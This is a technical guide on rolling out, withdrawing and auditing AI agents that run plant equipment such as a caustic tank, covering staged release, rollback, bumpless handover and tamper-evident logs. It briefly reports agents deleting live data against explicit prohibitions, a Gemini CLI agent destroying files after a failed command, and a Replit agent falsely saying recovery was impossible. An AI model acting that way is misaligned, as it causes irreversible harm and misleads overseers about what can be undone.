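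CrowdStrike already released its main program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the rule files skipped those stages. A separate program checked each file, and it also assumed 21 inputs. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the company said it had relied on tests from March, the checking program and its earlier successful releases.

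Ten days after the update, about 99% of the Windows machines were back online. CrowdStrike now releases rule files in stages. Each new file goes to a canary group and then to wider groups, with a waiting period after each step, and customers can choose where and when to install it.

Staging works best against faults like this one, which showed almost at once. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the computers first, the other 99% would have kept working. But the mismatch had gone unnoticed through months of normal use because no rule had yet used the 21st field. A stage that ends after a set number of days can miss such a fault. Its exit condition should also list situations that the new version must have handled, such as a nearly full tank or a frozen level gauge. If these don't arise naturally, engineers can create them on a test bench.

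An agent's prompt, limits and saved notes are also settings, not program code. A plant that stages new models but applies prompt edits to every tank at once has the same gap in its rollout process that CrowdStrike had.

### What the size of a stage depends on

The plant should start by identifying the worst credible harm, which is the worst outcome that could realistically follow from a mistake, however unlikely. For a caustic transfer, this is an overflow or a reaction with acid in the wrong tank. That harm should determine who approves the stage, because somebody has to accept the risk on the plant's behalf.

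Reversibility should determine whether a person confirms each order. An operator can restore a flow setting in seconds, but caustic in the wrong tank is slow to remove, and nobody can reverse a burn. When reversal is slow or impossible, withdrawing the new version after a mistake is too late to prevent the harm, so a person has to check the order before the agent carries it out.

The other two factors are the time until a fault shows and the number of units exposed. Together they determine how many more mistakes the agent makes before anybody discovers the first:

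further mistakes = units × actions per unit per day × failure rate × days until discovery

Suppose a company runs version 5 of its agent on ten tanks, each with three transfers a day, and the agent gets 1% of transfers wrong. The table shows the average number of further mistakes.

| Time until discovery | 1 tank | 10 tanks | 200 tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day, for a wrong level | 0.03 | 0.3 | 6 |
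| 7 days, for seal damage found at a weekly inspection | 0.2 | 2.1 | 42 |
| 90 days, for seal damage found at a quarterly inspection | 2.7 | 27 | 540 |

A single tank inspected quarterly would have nearly three more bad transfers before anybody noticed, while ten tanks inspected weekly would have about two. Finding faults sooner can therefore reduce the damage as much as exposing fewer tanks, and it lets the plant gather evidence faster.

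### Consequence classes for the caustic plant

Six security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommend a similar approach in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026). They advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. Organisations should increase an agent's access and independence in phases and reduce both after failures. A person should approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

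The agencies wrote the guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry, but it covers agents in IT environments and refers readers to CISA's separate principles for AI governance in OT. It gives no stage lengths or sizes, and no evidence that phased deployment has reduced accidents. It is also stricter than many plants might expect, because the agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. A 300-litre caustic transfer arguably isn't low-risk unless other protection covers its main hazards.

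The classes below rank actions only by harm and reversibility. They leave out the likelihood of harm because nobody knows it yet for a new version, and one purpose of a stage is to estimate it. The figures are illustrative and assume a plant with one tank and three transfers a day.

| Class of action | Approval | Duration | Exposure | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: read data | Engineer who maintains the agent | 3 days | All gauges, no commands | Every reported level is within 5 litres of the operator's own reading |
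| B: change a setpoint within a band | Shift supervisor | 4 days | One pump, between 18 and 22 litres a minute | No request outside the band, and steady flow |
| C: start a transfer | Operations and safety managers, plus an operator's confirmation of each order | 10 days of small portions and 9 days of full transfers, each followed by 2 days for laboratory results | One tank, at first 100 litres per order | No wrong or rejected orders, final level within 10 litres of target, normal laboratory results |
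| D: alter a limit | Full change review; the agent may propose the change but not make it | Test at once, then 30 days | One limit on one tank | The switch trips at its new setting and never during a correct transfer |

The band for class B has to account for the level switch. At 22 litres a minute, the tank would fill from the switch's setting to the brim in about 55 seconds, compared with 60 at the usual rate. That is probably acceptable, but at 40 litres a minute the tank would fill in only 30 seconds.

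Class D requires the strictest approval because a wrong limit can weaken protection against every later mistake. The agencies similarly advise organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

An update belongs to the highest class of action that it could influence. A new model for the caustic agent is in class C even if its developers only wanted better reports, because the same model also starts transfers. A plant can avoid this by using separate agents for reports and transfers. The agencies suggest roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. An update to an agent that can only read data would then be in class A and could go live within days. It could still cause harm, because an operator may act on an incorrect level report.

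Software outside the agent has to enforce the classes. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an agent that deleted a technology company's live data while trying to fix a problem, even though its prompt explicitly prohibited destructive or irreversible commands.

### Following one update for 30 days

Suppose the plant has approved version 5 for 30 days, with version 4 ready to take over. The release could go as follows:

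- **Days 1 to 3.** Version 5 reads the gauges and reports levels, and version 4 handles nine transfers as usual.
- **Days 4 to 7.** Version 5 may also adjust the flow within its band. Version 4 starts the 12 transfers.
- **Days 8 to 17.** Version 5 starts 30 transfers, each in three portions of 100 litres. An operator confirms the tank and the level before each portion. The local controller accepts only three portions per batch, so repeated orders cannot take the level above 450 litres.
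- **Days 18 and 19.** Version 4 handles the transfers while the laboratory analyses the last batches.
- **Days 20 to 28.** Version 5 makes 27 full transfers of 300 litres, and an operator confirms each one.
- **Days 29 and 30.** Version 4 takes over again until the last results arrive and the managers decide.

The small portions let the plant finish its normal work while reducing the harm from the wrong-tank error. If the operator misses the error once, 100 litres go into the wrong tank instead of 300.

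If all 57 transfers go well, the true failure rate is probably below about 5%, by the arithmetic used for the verification gates. At three transfers a day, a 5% rate would still mean roughly one bad order a week. Even the 5% estimate is optimistic, because 30 of the transfers were in small portions and may not show how reliable full ones are. The managers could reasonably approve version 5 on day 30, but they should keep the operator's confirmation. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 243 more transfers without a failure, or 81 days.

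Suppose the release goes less smoothly. On day 12, the level gauge is slow to update and version 5 orders a fourth portion. The controller rejects the order, so no caustic moves, but the exit condition counts rejected orders. Version 5 goes back to reading data, and version 4 takes over after the pump has stopped and an operator has checked the level. When a developer corrects the prompt, that creates a new version. The clean transfers from days 8 to 12 are not direct evidence about it, so the plant has to repeat at least those five days.

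### Why a canary is harder in a plant

In a canary release, engineers compare the old and new versions side by side, which is impossible with one tank. The plant can instead pick a version at random before each batch, so that both work through the same mix of shifts, seasons and equipment wear. This comparison is slow because version 5, handling half of the transfers, needs about 200 days to complete 299. One version can also affect the other's results. If version 5 leaves 10 litres too much in the tank, version 4 starts the next batch from the wrong level, so an operator should restore the same starting level before each batch.

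Serious accidents are also too rare to show whether a release is safe. If the level switch fails to stop one attempted overfill in 100, there should be about 100 attempts for every overflow. Engineers should therefore watch for near misses, such as switch trips, rejected orders and levels above 455 litres, and stop the release long before an accident. Some hazards give no such warning. For example, caustic in the wrong tank may not cause an unusual level until the liquids react.

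When units share equipment, a fault may not appear until late in the release. Suppose eight tanks draw from one supply line that can deliver 100 litres a minute, enough for five pumps. Version 4 spreads its transfers through the day, but version 5 starts them all at the beginning of the shift. Nothing goes wrong while only two tanks run version 5, but once all eight do, the pumps need 160 litres a minute and get 100. Each pump's flow falls to 12.5 litres a minute, and a 15-minute transfer takes 24 minutes. The plant should treat each increase in the number of tanks as a new stage, with its own exit condition, even if the software hasn't changed.

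If slightly strong caustic damages a seal over three months, a 30-day release will not reveal the damage. The plant can look for earlier signs, for instance by measuring the caustic's strength after every batch. It can also let version 5 go into normal use but keep version 4 ready and postpone final approval until somebody has inspected the seals on day 90.

### Updates that nobody announced

Operators can stage an update only if they know about it. When a vendor changes a hosted model without notice, the change can reach every customer's agent at once. A company with 200 caustic tanks could have the new version running all of them within hours.

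The usual remedy is to pin the version, which means setting the vendor's service to use one named model so that it doesn't automatically move the plant to a newer one. But pinning one part doesn't stop the others from changing, as CrowdStrike's customers found when they stayed on an older program and still received the new rules. A vendor could keep the model the same and change the filter that screens requests or the software that runs the model. Vendors also retire old models, which forces customers to update on the vendor's schedule.

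The plant has more control if it runs the model on its own server. Engineers can then record the model file's checksum, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and check that it still matches before each start. The six agencies go further and recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code, and that plants restrict them to approved versions of their tools. But a plant that runs the model locally has to find and install its own security fixes, and the models it can run may be less capable.

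A plant that uses a hosted model has to rely on its morning tests, which are more likely to catch a change if they include more requests. Suppose engineers send 50 requests, all of which the approved version answers correctly. If an unannounced change makes the model fail 10% of such requests, the test has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one failure. If the change affects only 1% of requests, the chance falls to about 40%. Sending 50 new requests each day for a week raises it to 97%, but repeating the same 50 would add much less. Engineers should therefore keep some requests fixed, so that results are easy to compare, and replace the rest each day.

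A morning test also cannot detect a change made later that day. Software outside the agent can read the model identifier that comes with each reply and block transfers if it differs from the approved one. This helps only if the vendor changes the identifier whenever it changes the model, so the contract should require that, along with advance notice of updates. If the morning test or the identifier check fails, the plant should treat the model as a new version, limit it to reading data and use fallback control for transfers.

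### The FDA's plans for repeated updates

Manufacturers of medical devices have a similar problem, because they want to keep improving their AI models after a regulator has approved them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows them to seek approval for future changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends a plan with three parts:

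- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA accepts it, the manufacturer can make each listed change without a new application. The FDA's recommendations are not legally binding. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), notes that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

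A chemical plant could use the same idea to reduce delays in change control. Its reviewers might approve in advance a plan that allows corrections to the wording of the agent's prompt if each one passes 300 offline requests and then the stages for class C. The plan would list the hazards and the protection against each. Developers could then release these corrections without a new review, but adding a second pump or raising the volume limit would still require one.

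The approach is less suitable for a new general-purpose model. The guidance, as reproduced by Innolitics, calls for "specific, planned device modifications". A manufacturer that retrains its own model on more scans can describe what it intends to change, but plant operators who receive a new model from a vendor may know little more than its name and test scores. Their plan can still specify the tests and stages, but the impact assessment would have to cover any order the agent's permissions allow.

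### What UN Regulation 156 requires

Vehicle manufacturers also update machines that can injure people, often over a wireless connection. UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect in January 2021, applies to cars, goods vehicles, trailers and agricultural vehicles that permit software updates. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its whole system of managing updates. According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, assessors examine this system through an audit and interviews.

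Before issuing an update, the manufacturer must identify which vehicles will receive it and check that it is compatible with their last known hardware and software. It must also identify which other systems depend on the updated one and assess whether the update affects anything that regulators have approved. For each update, the manufacturer records the purpose, the software versions before and after, the conditions for installation, and confirmation that the update passed its tests.

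The regulation also requires that a vehicle receiving a wireless update be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if the update fails or is interrupted. The vehicle must have enough power to finish the installation and to recover from a failure. If installing the update while driving may be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during the installation. If an update requires a skilled task, such as recalibrating a sensor, it can proceed only when a qualified person is present or in control.

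Most of this would work well at the caustic plant. Engineers would install version 5 only when the pump is off, the level is known and an operator is ready to take over. A compatibility check should reveal that a new driver uses gallons while the agent orders in litres. CrowdStrike's mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs was also a compatibility fault, but its checking program missed it because it contained the same wrong assumption. A plant should therefore test the parts together as well as compare their specifications.

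However, the regulation does not require staged release, so a manufacturer could comply and still send an update to every compatible vehicle on the same day. The requirement to restore the previous version covers updates that fail or stop during installation, but not those that install correctly and then make the vehicle behave badly, which is the main concern with a new agent version. The FDA's plans and the UN regulation both make repeated updates more orderly, but a plant still has to decide how many tanks to expose to a new version and for how long.

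### When may a plant skip a stage?

Stages can delay an urgent fix just as a review can. A correction for class C takes 23 days to go through its stages, and 69 transfers take place in that time. If the agent gets one transfer in 50 wrong, it would make one or two bad orders on average during those 23 days. Release engineers would therefore want to let the correction skip some stages.

Process-safety engineers would argue that even urgent fixes should be staged, because people write them in a hurry and test them least. The bypass that failed at Flixborough was a quick repair. CrowdStrike used its rule files to respond rapidly to new attacks, and after the July 2024 outage it decided that even these needed to be released in stages.

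The plant can resolve much of the dispute by containing a fault first and correcting it separately. Within minutes, an operator can stop using the agent for transfers, lower its volume limit or remove a tank from its list. These steps reduce what the agent can do, so they rarely need a trial. The corrected version can then go through its stages while the operator runs the 69 transfers by hand. Operators should still check that fallback control is ready, because suddenly withdrawing an agent that manages a reactor's cooling could be more dangerous than the fault.

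The case for skipping a stage is stronger when the plant can't contain the problem. It may have no operator who can run the process by hand, or attackers may be exploiting a flaw that it can't isolate. The managers must then compare the harm they expect during the delay with the harm a bad fix could do. Even then, they should usually shorten the first stage instead of removing it. An hour on one machine would have been enough to expose CrowdStrike's fault. A shortened stage gives little protection against a fault that takes weeks to appear, so the managers should keep the volume limits and the operator's confirmation in place for longer.

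Reducing the agent's authority should require less approval than increasing it. Anyone on shift should be able to reduce it immediately, without permission. Software can do the same for failures the plant has defined in advance, in line with the automatic rollback in *Statement 36*. Skipping a stage gives an untested version more authority, so it should require two signatures, one from the manager responsible for the plant and one from an engineer who understands the model. The developer who wrote the fix should advise them but not sign, and neither the vendor nor the agent should have a vote. If the two signatories can't both be reached, for example at night, the plant should stay on fallback control until they can.

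The permission to skip a stage should also expire, perhaps after 24 hours, so that the plant either completes the missing stage or withdraws the fix. Managers should count how often the plant skips stages. If it happens every month, the stages may be longer than the plant's hazards justify, or the agent may not be ready to run the pump.

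## What rollback restores, and how to keep the evidence

Staging limits how many tanks a bad version can reach, but the plant still has to withdraw that version once somebody notices the fault. Engineers call this a rollback. The term covers three jobs, two done on computers in minutes and one done in the plant that can take days.

### Three things called rollback

| What the plant restores | At the caustic tank | Usual time | What it leaves unchanged |
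|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | Version 4 of the model, prompt and harness replaces version 5 | Minutes | Limits, saved notes, orders already sent |
| Settings | The largest permitted transfer goes back from 400 litres to 300 | Minutes, if somebody kept the old values | Liquid already in the tank |
| Condition of the plant | Workers pump out the excess caustic | Hours or days | Damage to seals, product or people |

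Settings are easy to forget because many of them are stored outside the agent. The gateway stores the limits, the local controller stores the target flow, and the driver stores the units. Reinstalling version 4's files changes none of these. If the plant raised the transfer limit to 400 litres for version 5 and then restores only the model, version 4 will run with a limit that its reviewers never approved.

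CISA and its partner agencies advise plants to define a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore a system from backup. For the caustic agent, this state would be a dated list of every part and setting that worked together. A backup can't restore anything in the third row of the table, which requires what Gray called compensation.

### When another physical action can make up for the first

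Suppose version 5 repeats its order and the level switch stops the pump at 480 litres. If the original 150 litres were water, the batch should have contained two parts of caustic solution to one part of water. It now has 330 litres of caustic to 150 of water, so it is too strong.

Adding 15 litres of water would correct the strength but bring the tank to 495 litres, five below the brim and well past the level at which filling should stop. Pumping out 30 litres of the mixture first and then adding about 14 litres of water is safer, and gives the right strength at 464 litres. However, it requires workers to find a suitable vessel, connect a hose and handle strong alkali they would otherwise not have touched. The plant should review a compensating action as carefully as the original transfer.

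| Original action | Compensating action | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the flow from 20 to 22 litres a minute | Set it back | Any extra liquid already delivered |
| Move a robot arm | Move it back | Something may now be in its path |
| Overfill the right tank by 30 litres | Pump some out and correct the strength | Workers handle caustic again |
| Overheat a protein sample | None; discard it and use a spare | There may be no spare |
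| Pump caustic into acid | None; cool the tank and keep people away | Heat, and perhaps a damaged tank |

If no action can compensate for an order's effects, protection has to be in place before the order is given, for example a valve interlock, an operator's confirmation or smaller portions.

Some agent software labels actions by whether they can be reversed. *HACP* (Sun, 2026) proposed a protocol through which AI agents would operate small hardware devices. Each tool declares whether it supports rollback, and the highest of four risk levels covers actions that are irreversible, destructive or safety-critical. In the draft's example, a tool that switches an output line on or off supports rollback. That label is reasonable if the line controls a small lamp, but if it controls a pump, switching it off stops the flow without bringing back the liquid already pumped. Engineers therefore have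 to choose the label based on the equipment connected to the line. The draft was one person's submission, not a standard, and it expired in November 2026.

The agent that made the mistake is a poor choice to plan the repair. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how a user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and destroyed the files one by one by moving them to the nonexistent folder. When asked to undo this, it looked for the files in that same folder. In another case, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database and then reported that a rollback was impossible. The owner tried one anyway and recovered the data.

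An agent that handles caustic could go wrong in the same way. If its notes wrongly place the caustic in tank 2, its repair plan will start by emptying tank 2. An engineer should plan the compensation from sensor readings and treat the agent's account of what can be undone as a suggestion at most. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks in agents that respond to sound, lists how to contain actions and recover from them among the field's unresolved problems.

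### An old version on a changed plant

Version 4 passed its tests on the plant as it was before version 5 was deployed. Version 5 may have changed the plant in ways that make version 4 unsafe.

Suppose version 5 follows a new procedure that leaves 200 litres in the tank between batches instead of 150. After a rollback, version 4 still orders its usual 300 litres, and only the level switch prevents the 500-litre tank from filling to the brim.

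Saved data can cause the same kind of trouble. Suppose version 5 records the tank level as a percentage and saves "66", meaning 330 litres. Version 4 reads this as 66 litres and calculates that the tank needs another 384 litres to reach 450. The transfer limit cuts the order to 300 litres, which is still far more than the tank has room for.

Slower changes to the plant also matter, such as a switch to stronger caustic or a faster pump while version 5 was running. CISA's guidance notes that changes to a production process can make an AI model less accurate, and this applies to a restored model as much as to one in use. The longer version 5 has been running, the weaker the old test results are as evidence that version 4 is safe.

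Engineers can check for some of these problems by testing the rollback before a release. On a test bench, they run version 5 for a while and then switch to version 4, leaving version 5's saved notes and settings in place. The 30-day release also tests the rollback, because version 4 takes over the real transfers again on day 18. If version 4 can't read what version 5 has saved, engineers find out while they are still watching both versions closely.

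### Handing over without a jump in output

Fallback control has to run the process until somebody has checked that version 4 is fit to return. The handover can itself disturb the process. Bumpless transfer is a change of controller that causes no sudden jump in the output to the equipment.

Cooling a reactor shows the problem more clearly than filling a tank. Suppose an agent has been adjusting a cooling valve, which is now 60% open, and the reactor is 2 degrees above its target. The fallback is a conventional controller that calculates the valve opening from two terms:

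valve opening = gain × error + stored term

The error is the number of degrees above the target. The stored term builds up from past errors and lets the controller keep the valve partly open when the error is zero. Say the gain is 5% per degree and the stored term is still 35% from the controller's last use. If the reactor is 2 degrees above the target, the controller's first output is 5 × 2 + 35 = 45%. The valve suddenly moves from 60% open to 45%, which reduces the cooling of a reactor that is already too hot.

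To avoid this, the fallback controller follows the agent's output while it waits and keeps recalculating the stored term:

stored term = agent's valve opening − gain × error

In this example, the stored term is 60 − 10 = 50%. If the controller takes over at this moment, its first output is 10 + 50 = 60%, so the valve doesn't move. The stored term then grows because the reactor is still too warm, and the valve opens further.

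A smooth handover is only desirable if the agent's last output was reasonable. If a faulty version had closed the valve to 5%, a bumpless transfer would start from 5% and correct the error slowly. The plant therefore needs a range of acceptable outputs. If the agent's last output is within that range, the fallback starts from it. Otherwise, the fallback goes straight to a safe opening that engineers have chosen in advance.

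Whoever or whatever takes over a batch transfer must continue from the amount already transferred as well as the current flow rate. If an operator takes over the caustic transfer at 330 litres, 120 litres remain. A fallback program that took over at the same point and added its default of 300 litres would set a total of 630 litres for a 500-litre tank.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

The case of Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, shows what can happen when staff remove new software before they know what is wrong. It involves shares, not liquids, but the public record is unusually detailed. The main account is the US securities regulator's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the order's findings.

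Knight's order router took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter out of Power Peg to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg after the change.

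In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a trading programme that would open on 1 August. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no marker on each order. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

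When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders. While looking for the cause, staff uninstalled the new code from the seven healthy servers. Power Peg was still on those machines and customers' orders still carried the flag, so the seven servers began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

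In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight could not take the trades back. It was left with billions of dollars in positions it had never meant to take, and it lost more than $460 million on them.

Knight had restored an old software version without restoring the old meaning of the flag, the same kind of mismatch as version 4 reading a percentage as litres. The release engineers' rule of suspecting the latest change first is sensible, but it failed in this case because the newest code was sound and the old code was dangerous.

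From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails could have helped staff diagnose the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them for diagnosis afterwards. Staff also saw unwanted shares piling up in one account, but that account collected positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares came from.

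Disconnecting the router would have limited the loss whichever version was at fault. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Staff at a plant need the same kind of guidance, but they may also have to keep the cooling running while they disconnect the agent.

### Withdrawing a version in six steps

Suppose version 5 orders the 300-litre transfer twice, and the local controller puts the second order in a queue behind the first. An operator notices nine minutes into the first transfer, when the tank holds about 330 litres. The plant could withdraw version 5 in this order:

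1. Bring the equipment to its safe state. The operator stops the pump and closes the valve at the local panel. For a cooling loop, the operator would hand the valve to fallback control instead.
2. Block new commands. The gateway refuses every command from the agent, and the operator deletes the second order from the controller's queue. An engineer also stops any script that the agent has started. It is better to pause the harness than to shut it down, because shutting it down erases its working memory.
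3. Copy the evidence record. Engineers start with the data that will disappear soonest, such as the harness's working memory and the controller's recent readings. They then copy the agent's notes, settings and software.
4. Revert. Engineers install version 4 on a separate disk or machine, with its own prompt, driver, settings and notes. A second engineer compares every machine with the list for the known good state, which is the check that Knight lacked. Version 4 can't send commands yet.
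5. Reconcile the software's data with sensor readings. The pump should have delivered 180 litres. If the tank gauge shows 326 litres and the supply tank has dropped by 176, the two readings agree, and an engineer corrects version 4's data to 326. If they disagree, nobody orders more caustic until a person has settled the question.
6. Hold for release. The agent stays blocked until a named person has checked the first five steps and accepted the state of the tank. Legal rules on restarting machines may add further conditions.

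The first two steps should happen within seconds of each other, since an agent that still has access could start the pump again. A single switch that puts the pump under local control can do both.

The safe state comes first because blocking an agent has different effects on different equipment. In Sun's draft protocol, closing an agent's session cancels its unfinished tasks, but the server must let any hardware operation already under way finish. If the whole transfer is one operation, the pump would keep running after the cancellation. If the transfer is two steps, "start the pump" and "stop the pump", the cancellation could arrive between them, and the second would never run.

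People under pressure are most likely to swap steps 3 and 4. Copying comes first because reverting can permanently destroy the evidence, and copying rarely adds danger once the equipment is in its safe state. This order is based on engineering judgement and cases like Knight, not on trials with agents in plants.

The plant should rehearse the whole sequence, including the period when people run the process. CISA recommends that a plant's safety and incident procedures include ways to bypass or replace an AI system. It also warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand.

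### How a rollback destroys evidence

A snapshot is a saved copy of a whole disk. If engineers respond to a fault at 09:09 by restoring the snapshot from 02:00, they erase seven hours of logs along with the faulty software, unless the logs were on another disk.

Many agents run in containers, which are isolated packages that hold a program and the files it needs. Deployment tools usually delete the old container when they start its replacement. This also deletes any files the agent has written, except those on separate storage that engineers have attached.

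Memory is the third weak point. Restoring version 4's notes may overwrite the note that led version 5 to the wrong tank. Equipment also overwrites its data. A local controller that stores 5,000 readings and takes ten a second replaces them all in just over eight minutes. If the plant spends ten minutes on the rollback before anybody copies the readings, the readings from the moment of the fault will be gone.

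Automatic rollback makes these losses more likely, because it can finish before anybody knows there is evidence to save. Engineers also cannot count on recreating the fault later, because the model's output varies and a vendor may have changed the model.

The best protection is to send each log entry immediately to append-only storage, which allows new entries but not changes or deletions. The storage should be on a machine the agent can't log in to, and the agent's developers shouldn't be able to delete entries either. The gateway and the local controller should send their own entries separately, so that a faulty harness can't leave an order out of every log. CISA's general advice to use one-way transfers for data leaving an OT network suits this arrangement.

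Vanlightly recommends borrowing two practices from databases. The first is journaling, which means recording each operation before carrying it out. If the harness crashes just after sending an order, the log still contains a record of the order. The second is to correct a wrong entry by adding a new one and leaving the old one in place.

The storage can also fail, for example because the disk is full. If it does, the gateway should refuse new transfers until logging works again, but it must still pass on any command to stop the pump.

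### A hash chain with three entries

Append-only storage still depends on the people who manage it, but a hash chain makes later changes easier to detect. Each entry in the chain has a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry's data and the previous entry's hash.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which is designed so that nobody can feasibly find two entries with the same fingerprint. A much weaker function is enough to show how the chain works:

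fingerprint = remainder of (31 × previous fingerprint + litres) ÷ 997

The first entry uses 1 as the previous fingerprint, which gives 31 + 300 = 331. The second gives 31 × 331 + 330 = 10,591, which leaves a remainder of 621. The last column shows the fingerprints if somebody later changes the first order from 300 litres to 200.

| Entry | Litres | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
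|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00, agent orders a transfer | 300 | 331 | 231 |
| 09:09, operator stops the pump at the calculated level | 330 | 621 | 512 |
| 09:20, operator measures the level by hand | 326 | 634 | 246 |

If the forger changes only the order, the order no longer matches its stored fingerprint of 331. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate all three fingerprints, and the last one changes from 634 to 246. Anyone who wrote down 634 that morning can see that the log has changed.

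That outside copy is essential because somebody who controls the whole log can rewrite every entry and produce a chain with no internal errors. Deleting the last entry also leaves a valid chain, ending in 621. The plant could guard against both by sending the latest fingerprint to another organisation every hour or printing it on the shift report.

An intact chain proves only that the entries have not changed since somebody saved the fingerprint, not that they were true. If the gauge was stuck at 330 litres, the chain preserves a wrong reading. It also can't show whether any orders failed to reach the log, who wrote an entry, or whether the clock was right. The first entry is good evidence that the log received an order for 300 litres, but it doesn't show how much caustic went into the tank.

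Sun makes chaining optional and also acknowledges that the protocol does not protect against an attacker who can reconfigure the server itself.

### What the record has to hold

An investigator needs to trace an order from the request that prompted it to the liquid in the tank. Each row in the table covers a link in that chain that could be missing.

| Evidence | A question it can answer |
|---|---|
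| Identifiers of the model, prompt, harness, tools and driver | Did the vendor change the model that morning? |
| Settings and limits in force | Was the largest permitted transfer 300 litres or 400? |
| Everything the model received, including saved notes | Did the agent have last week's tank level? |
| The model's full output and the command the driver sent | Did 300 litres become 300 gallons on the way? |
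| Approvals, with names and times | Did the operator confirm tank 2 or tank 3? |
| Accepted and rejected orders | Had the agent tried a fourth portion before? |
| Raw readings from at least two independent sensors | Was the level gauge stuck? |
| Alarms, switch trips and manual actions | Did the switch or a person stop the pump? |
| The time of each handover, and the difference between clocks | Which version was in charge at 09:09? |

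Even small clock differences cause confusion. If the agent's server runs 40 seconds ahead of the local controller, the pump can appear to have started before the agent ordered it. At 20 litres a minute, the pump also moves about 13 litres in that time.

CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's inputs, outputs and timestamps, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from people and ordinary machines. Otherwise, an order from the agent could look like one from the operator whose account it uses.

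Sun's draft describes a sensible log, but one that could omit evidence an investigator needs. The draft requires an entry when a task is accepted, when a step starts or finishes, and when a session opens or closes, but not when a task is rejected, so a refused fourth portion might not be recorded. Its sample entry also stores a hash of the command's details instead of the details. An investigator could check whether the order was for 300 litres by hashing that guess, but couldn't read the amount from the entry.

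The record should include any explanation the model generated for its choice, but investigators should treat it with caution. In the Replit case, the evidence included the agent's incorrect report that the data was gone.

Limited storage is seldom a good reason to keep less data. Twenty sensors that each produce a 16-byte reading every second generate about 28 megabytes a day, or roughly 50 gigabytes in five years. Camera footage takes far more space, so a plant might keep all of it for a few weeks and after that only the hours around an incident.

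### Legal duties to log and investigate

The EU has adopted logging requirements for machines and high-risk AI, but as of December 2026 they don't apply yet. Those in the Machinery Regulation will take effect first. A correction moved the regulation's starting date from 14 to 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy.

The regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires manufacturers to design machinery so that it identifies the software it needs to operate safely. The machinery must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software and of any change to that software or its configuration. Two further duties set retention periods:

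- The machinery must be able to keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded to it, for five years after each upload.
- If its behaviour can evolve and it operates with some autonomy, it must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems. That data must remain available for one year.

Both logs exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machinery when a national authority makes a reasoned request. They cover much less than the evidence record. The caustic agent runs on a separate server and isn't meant to perform a safety function, so its prompts and orders may not appear in either log, and a plant that wants to know why an agent chose the wrong tank needs to keep its own record.

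The boundary may shift if software limits start to count as safety functions. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* argues that a file restricting a robot arm's speed and angles under the Model Hardware Standard performs such a function and may be a regulated safety component. This is a journalist's reading of the law, not an official ruling, but if regulators agree, each new version of that file could belong in the five-year log.

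The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems require automatic event logs. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers to keep those logs for at least six months. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules through an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include some critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

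The Omnibus also exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide that reproduces the amendments, shows that the added requirements must reflect the AI Act's articles on keeping logs and reporting serious incidents, and apply by 2 August 2028. Eurogip, a French occupational-risk body, cautions that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

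An agent that doses caustic at a drinking-water works might fall under the earlier date. Under the amended definition, a component can count as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, even if its purpose isn't to prevent harm. The owner would still have to check whether Annex III lists the agent's use.

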